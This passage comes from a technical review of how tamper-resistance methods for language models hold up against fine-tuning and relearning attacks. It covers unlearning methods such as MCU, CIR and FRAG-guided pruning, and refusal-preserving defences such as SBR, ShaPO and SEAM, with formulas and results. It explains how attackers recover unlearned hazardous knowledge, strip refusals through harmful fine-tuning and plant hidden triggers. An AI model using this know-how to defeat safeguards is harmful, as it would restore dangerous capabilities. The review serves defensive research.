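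No published study appears to meet all these conditions. Peng and colleagues measured their models beforehand but attacked only two. Guo and colleagues flattened too few models to establish a correlation, and those models still collapsed. *TamperBench* reports outcomes from 40 trials for each of nine attacks on each model, but it doesn't measure sharpness. Adding those measurements would take little compute compared with the roughly 7,500 attack runs. Its base and post-trained models would be a demanding first test, because post-training seems to have changed resistance in opposite directions in Llama-3 and Qwen3.

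## What explains resistance better than flatness alone?

No study has yet shown that sharpness predicts which models resist fine-tuning. Several rival explanations focus on where in the network a safeguard is located or what an attacker's data can affect, and some have been tested in ways that flatness has not. The explanations for unlearning are the most developed, because researchers can compare a model's activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning.

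### Directions that relearning restores first

Xiao and colleagues, whose long attacks erased most of SAM's benefit, also examined what unlearning changes inside Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the outputs of the feed-forward blocks on the text to forget and computed their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning by gradient ascent moved the activations mainly along the first few components, which held most of the variance. Relearning reversed this movement, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less of the movement along the minor components. NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking showed the same pattern, as did unlearning with LoRA.

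To explain this, Xiao and colleagues derive a formula for the share of unlearning's effect that relearning reverses along one component:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. With c = 0.01, five relearning steps reverse 99% of the change along a dominant component with a variance of 100, but only 5% along a minor one with a variance of 1. Reversing 99% of the change along the minor component takes 500 steps.

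So the formula alone predicts a delay, though possibly a very long one. Xiao and colleagues argue separately for lasting protection. Dominant components carry features that many texts on a topic share, so gradients from different texts add up. Minor components mostly carry details of single texts, and their gradients cancel when the attacker averages over a batch. This argument covers facts missing from the attacker's data, but an attacker who has the removed text would not need to reconstruct its details from other texts.

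The derivation also relies on two rough approximations: that the network is linear near its starting weights, and that a training step on one text shifts the activations on every other text in the same simple way.

Minor-component unlearning (MCU) applies this idea. Before unlearning, it finds the average activation on the forget text and the leading principal components, and it subtracts these directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Changes along the dominant components then no longer lower the loss, so unlearning has to rely on the other components. The table gives accuracy on held-out facts after the same relearning attacks as before. Guessing would score about 25%.

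| Unlearning method | Cyber | Cyber, with MCU | Biology | Biology, with MCU | Dates | Dates, with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.9 | 49.8 | 48.7 | 64.3 | 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 57.5 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| RMU and CIR | 50.5 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 39.5 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 37.2 | 31.6 | 29.7 | 26.4 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

Without the gradient-filtering method CIR, MCU helped by less than 4 points in five of six cases. If dominant components were the main reason for fragile unlearning, removing them from the loss should have helped more. The effect may have been small because MCU changes only the loss, and the resulting weight update can still disturb dominant components.

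A control experiment gives better evidence that direction matters. Starting from MLP Breaking with CIR, Xiao and colleagues removed 32 directions from the loss. On cybersecurity, accuracy after relearning was 31.6 when they removed the dominant directions, 36.9 when they removed middle-ranked components and 37.6 when they removed random directions. The advantage remained when they compared models that had forgotten equally well before the attack (32.6 with MCU, 38.9 without). On biology, however, leaving the average activation out of the removed directions raised accuracy after relearning from 26.4 to 35.4, which is worse than not using MCU. The method therefore depends on details that have no special role in the theory.

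Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack that trains the unlearned model's activations to match the original model's. MCU resisted it well, with accuracies of 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. But anyone who has the original model has no reason to attack the unlearned one, so this tests the mechanism more than a realistic threat.

### Forgetting where the attacker's loss is flat

Sondej and Yang developed CIR ("collapse of irrelevant representations") after noticing how imprecise ordinary unlearning is. In a small Llama model, they computed the weight update for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France. That update would weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as the fact about France. There are many ways to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", and most of them damage something general, such as how the model processes the word "capital".

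For one token, the weight update in a linear layer is

ΔW = −η g aᵀ

where a is the activation entering the layer, g is the gradient of the unlearning loss at the layer's output, and η is the learning rate. The activations for the two capitals are very similar, so the updates are too. CIR removes the average and the leading principal components from both a and g, then forms the update from what remains. Sondej and Yang settled on 24 components for activations and 36 for gradients, and recomputed them after each pass through the data. The whole procedure took less than three seconds of GPU time per fact.

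Xiao and colleagues later gave CIR an interpretation in terms of curvature. They approximate the Hessian of the attacker's relearning loss by combining the average of aaᵀ with the average of ggᵀ. A direction in the weights then has a curvature λ = αβ, where α measures how strongly the attacker's text activates it and β how strongly the attacker's gradients do. If the original weights are a minimum of the relearning loss, the part of the unlearning change that remains after T steps of gradient descent is

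(1 − ηλ)ᵀ ≈ exp(−ηλT)

where the superscript T is the number of steps, not a transpose. CIR removes the directions with the largest α and β, which leaves those with low curvature.

The two-weight loss from earlier, L = ½(100x² + y²), can represent the attacker's loss, with the original model at (0, 0). At a learning rate of 0.001, 50 steps of relearning leave 0.5% of a change along x and 95% of a change along y, so a developer who wants the change to last should make it along y.

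This explanation still depends on curvature, but of the attacker's loss rather than the forget loss. SAM flattens the forget loss around the unlearned model, while CIR does not reshape the loss and instead chooses directions in which the attacker's loss is already flat. Moving in such a direction barely changes the attacker's loss, so it can erase a fact only if the fact's own loss is steep there. This is possible when the attacker trains on other facts, as in the held-out tests. If the attacker has text stating the same fact, the attacker's loss also becomes steep in that direction, and the protection should shrink.

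Xiao and colleagues assume, without showing it, that the directions CIR removes match the steepest directions of the attacker's loss. Their formula describes plain gradient descent with fixed curvature, but AdamW takes relatively larger steps where gradients are small, which would speed up recovery in flat directions. Springer and colleagues also argued that curvature can change the gradient's direction during training and move the model towards sensitive directions.

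The experimental evidence for CIR is stronger than the theory behind it. In both sets of experiments, CIR improved resistance to relearning by far more than SAM usually did on its own. Sondej and Yang report that it lowered accuracy after the attack by 80 times as much as the best earlier method on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. Those ratios are so large mainly because the earlier methods barely lowered accuracy. A more serious limitation is that CIR treats whatever is common across texts as irrelevant. That suits isolated facts, but Sondej and Yang point out that tendencies such as deceptiveness may rely on very common representations. A tendency to refuse may be similar, so CIR offers no obvious way to make refusals durable.

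Even facts can survive in other languages after being unlearned in one. The update that unlearned the French capital in English had 54% as much effect on the German version of the sentence, 16% as much on the Russian and 4% as much on the Portuguese. A developer would probably have to unlearn a fact in several languages.

### Does damage to general ability make forgetting reversible?

Sondej and Yang offer a simpler explanation than curvature. When unlearning breaks general representations, an attacker can repair them by training the model on ordinary text about the subject, because that text uses the same representations. Training on such text can't reverse the unlearning in this way if the general representations were never broken.

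Their evidence comes from the 50 runs with the 0.1% threshold for loss on retained text. In each run, they recorded accuracy at that threshold, continued unlearning beyond it, and then attacked the model by relearning until accuracy stopped rising. Accuracy recovered at most to its level at the threshold. Allowing CIR to do ten times as much damage, up to 1%, hardly improved its resistance, although the probability of generating the removed answers kept falling. Deeb and Roger had allowed 5% damage in their tests, which Sondej and Yang think explains why almost none of the unlearning survived.

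All 50 runs used versions of CIR on one model and one dataset, though with different losses, learning rates and numbers of removed components. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held, so the same runs cannot confirm it. Other results do not fit a strict threshold. On the dates dataset, Xiao and colleagues let RMU with CIR raise the loss on Wikipedia text by 10%, and MLP Breaking with CIR by 1%, but relearning raised held-out accuracy by 6.7 points in both cases.

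Disruption may be a symptom of the direction problem. Updates along widely shared directions damage general ability and are also easy to reverse, so the two would occur together even if the damage did not cause the reversal. Disruption is still a useful warning sign because a developer can measure it during unlearning without running an attack. But low disruption is not enough. When Sondej and Yang held two earlier methods to the 0.1% limit, neither lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, so there was almost no forgetting to protect.

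### Which weights an edit changes

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues try to predict resistance from the weights alone. They measure whether unlearning changed the weights that matter most for the forget data and spared those that matter for everything else, rather than how far the model moved. Siddiqui and colleagues had argued that unlearned models resist relearning better when they lie further from the original in weight space, but random noise can also move a model a long way without making it forget anything.

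For the weight W_ij that connects input j to output i, let f_j and r_j be the average strength of that input on forget and retained text. The weight's importance to each kind of text is

F_ij = |W_ij| × f_j / r_j and R_ij = |W_ij| × r_j / f_j

If D contains the squared change in every weight, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

A high score means that the changes fall mainly on weights whose inputs are active on the forget text but not on the retained text. Such changes should survive fine-tuning on retained text because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so a weight whose input is near zero hardly moves. This argument weakens if the attacker has forget text, which activates those inputs again.

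Chen and colleagues nevertheless tested FRAG against an attacker who had both kinds of data. They used TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, and measured how much more of the removed text they could extract after one epoch of fine-tuning. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with this increase, so a value near −1 is best.

| Models included | Weight distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
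| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| Both sizes, 30 unlearned models | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Both sizes, without Chen and colleagues' own method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

This is closer to a real test of prediction than anything available for sharpness. Scoring the smaller model took only 25 seconds, while the shortest attack took about half an hour. But the 30 models come from only five unlearning methods, so they are far from independent. FRAG also separates methods that prune selected weights from methods that change all weights a little, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks methods of the second kind only coarsely.

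The averages suggest that FRAG may rank the four methods that change all the weights in reverse order. RMU had the highest FRAG on both models and was weakened most by the attack, while NPO had the lowest, or tied for it, and was weakened least. The correlations use individual models rather than these averages, but a developer choosing between ordinary unlearning methods should not rely on FRAG.

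Chen and colleagues turned the principle into a method by pruning (setting to zero) the 3% of feed-forward weights that best met their criterion. On the smaller Llama model, extraction strength after the combined attack was 0.104, compared with 0.331 for NPO. A score of 1 means the model can recite the removed answers without help. The pruned model was also less useful before the attack, with a usefulness score of 0.384 against 0.487 for NPO. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, pruning for cybersecurity lowered general knowledge from 78.8% to 66.8%. Some of the resistance may come from the model being less capable overall.

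### Other routes through a large model

Unlearning changes a limited set of facts, while refusals have to hold for almost any harmful request. Lu and colleagues argue that constraints on weights, gradients or activations fail to preserve refusals because a large model is redundant, so training can produce the same harmful behaviour in many ways and a defence blocks only some of them.

Researchers trained a model on harmful examples while limiting how far its weights could move. Between steps 60 and 600, the weights' distance from the aligned model fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88, while the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Harmless training moved the weights more than twice as far. The harmful training must have moved the weights sideways, at a roughly constant distance from the aligned model, until they produced harmful answers. This is a problem for any flatness guarantee that depends on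 distance alone, unless its safe radius is smaller than the distance a customer's fine-tuning job requires.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues let LoRA change each weight matrix only through a single random input direction, fixed during training. The attack succeeded in every random trial. They conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in the weights. This slightly overstates the result, because the attack could still adjust thousands of numbers per matrix that set how the matrix's outputs responded to its random direction. But the result shows that blocking a few known harmful directions is unlikely to be enough.

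Their alternative, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), constrains the one place every route has to pass through. A fixed output matrix turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token, so a model cannot begin a harmful answer without changing that state. Before fine-tuning, the provider stores the aligned model's final state h_ref for a few harmful prompts, called anchors. The training loss is then

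customer's task loss + λ × average of ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖² over the anchors

With eight anchors and 10% harmful data, the average harmful score on Llama-3.1-8B was 5.7, versus 70.7 for ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on the customers' tasks was unchanged. With 30% harmful data, the harmful score on SST2 was only 7.3. The anchors added 7% to training time. Even a single random anchor reduced the score to about 6, apparently because the aligned model maps most harmful prompts to similar final states. In a test of hidden triggers, where a customer trains the model to comply only when a prompt contains a specific pattern, SBR reduced the harmful score on triggered prompts from 65.7 to 4.7.

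SBR did much better than Booster or Vaccine in the same tests, without flattening the loss landscape. But the comparison is uneven, because SBR acts throughout the customer's training while Booster and Vaccine act only beforehand. SBR anchors only the state from which the model produces its first token, so it relies on the rest of the answer following from that opening. Lu and colleagues do not claim that it stops jailbreaks. Redundancy explains well why many defences fail, but only a provider who runs the fine-tuning can use SBR as a remedy.

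### Flattening only the neurons that matter for safety

ShaPO (sharpness-aware preference optimization) still aims for flatness, but only in a small part of the network. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* that flattening the alignment loss in every direction restricts weights unrelated to safety that the model needs for unfamiliar prompts.

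ShaPO trains a linear probe to distinguish safe from unsafe answers using the model's final-layer activations. It ranks neurons by how closely their output vectors align with the probe's direction. Perturbing only top-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, produced over 80% of the worst-case increase in alignment loss. ShaPO restricts SAM's uphill step to the top 1% of neurons, then updates the model using the gradient at the perturbed weights.

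The table compares the options on Llama-3-8B aligned with direct preference optimisation. It gives attack success rates in percent, as scored by two judges, on prompts like those in training and on four unfamiliar benchmarks.

| Neurons perturbed in training | Familiar, judge 1 | Familiar, judge 2 | Unfamiliar, judge 1 | Unfamiliar, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 16.9 |
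| Random selection | 26.9 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 16.9 |
| All | 25.6 | 13.0 | 26.8 | 15.1 |
| Safety-critical 1% | 27.3 | 13.9 | 26.3 | 14.1 |

Choosing the right neurons clearly works better than choosing random ones on unfamiliar prompts. But the gain over ordinary SAM is at most a point, and SAM did better on familiar prompts. ShaPO's headline results are much stronger, with an average attack success rate of 1.4% or less on the unfamiliar benchmarks. Most of that improvement seems to come from a stronger underlying loss designed for unreliable preference data, which reached 2.1% without ShaPO.

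Yang and colleagues also report that the largest curvature within the selected neurons' weights fell from 9.5 with that loss to 6.2 with ShaPO. Their formula makes the safe distance inversely proportional to the square root of curvature, so the model could move about 23% further before becoming unsafe, if nothing else changed. This applies only to movement within those weights, and fine-tuning can also change the other 99% of neurons, which is the kind of detour Lu and colleagues describe. The main experiments test unfamiliar prompts and mislabelled training preferences rather than later fine-tuning, so it remains unclear whether selective flatness makes refusals more durable.

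### Making harmful training destroy the model

SEAM gives up on making harmful examples hard to learn and tries to make learning them ruinous. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train a model so that the gradient on harmful data, g_a, points away from the gradient on harmless data, g_b. They minimise

unlearning loss + α × refusal loss + β × cos(g_a, g_b)

where the unlearning loss rewards a high loss on harmful answers. A fine-tuning step of size η along −g_a changes the harmless loss by about −η g_a · g_b. If the gradients point in opposing directions, this is positive, and each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. Minimising the cosine directly would require the Hessian, so SEAM estimates the necessary products by comparing gradients at nearby weights, much as SAM and Booster do.

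SEAM lowered Llama2-7B's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks. To test whether the defence transfers, Wang and colleagues trained it on seven categories of harm from BeaverTails and attacked with the other seven. Their harmfulness score is a classifier's average output on a scale from 0 to 100, so it is not comparable with the harmful scores in other studies.

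| Attack's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | General ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Strong attacks wreck the model, as intended. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a defence passes gentle tests and fails when the learning rate rises. But under the gentlest attack, shown in the first row, the model narrowly meets Wang and colleagues' definition of compromised, which requires harmfulness above 10 and general ability above 30%.

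Self-destruction also cannot be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues mixed 20% harmful data into harmless instructions, the harmfulness score was 9.5 with SEAM and 76.6 without it. The SEAM model's general ability stayed at 50.8%, so its resistance in this test probably came from the unlearning loss or smaller harmful gradients. Their ablation supports the view that different parts of SEAM produce resistance and self-destruction, since attacks no longer damaged general ability when the cosine term was removed.

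The trap also has a theoretical gap. Unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some weight changes lower both losses at once, and a large model probably has many such changes because it is redundant. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood an attack that also trained on harmless data and one that added random noise to the gradients. They leave open whether it would withstand attacks designed to preserve the model's abilities and whether it works on very large models.

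### Leaving the material out

Every method so far tries to protect a change made to a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. A developer can instead remove the material from the training data, so that fine-tuning has nothing to restore.

The TOFU experiments by Chen and colleagues include a reference model that never saw the forget data. The combined attack raised its extraction strength only from 0.064 to 0.071, but raised RMU's from 0.105 to 0.742. The attack data included the removed text, and one epoch of training taught the reference model almost none of it. The large increases in the unlearned models must therefore have come mostly from knowledge that unlearning had left in place. Neither flattening the loss nor placing the edit well made an unlearned model as resistant as the reference model.

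TOFU is an easy case for filtering because the authors it describes are fictional and nothing else in the training data mentions them. Hazardous knowledge overlaps with ordinary science and programming, so a filter will either miss some of it or discard useful text. Hacking, for instance, relies heavily on general programming ability, which developers have good reason to keep. Developers also have to filter before training, and a longer attack could still teach the model the missing material.
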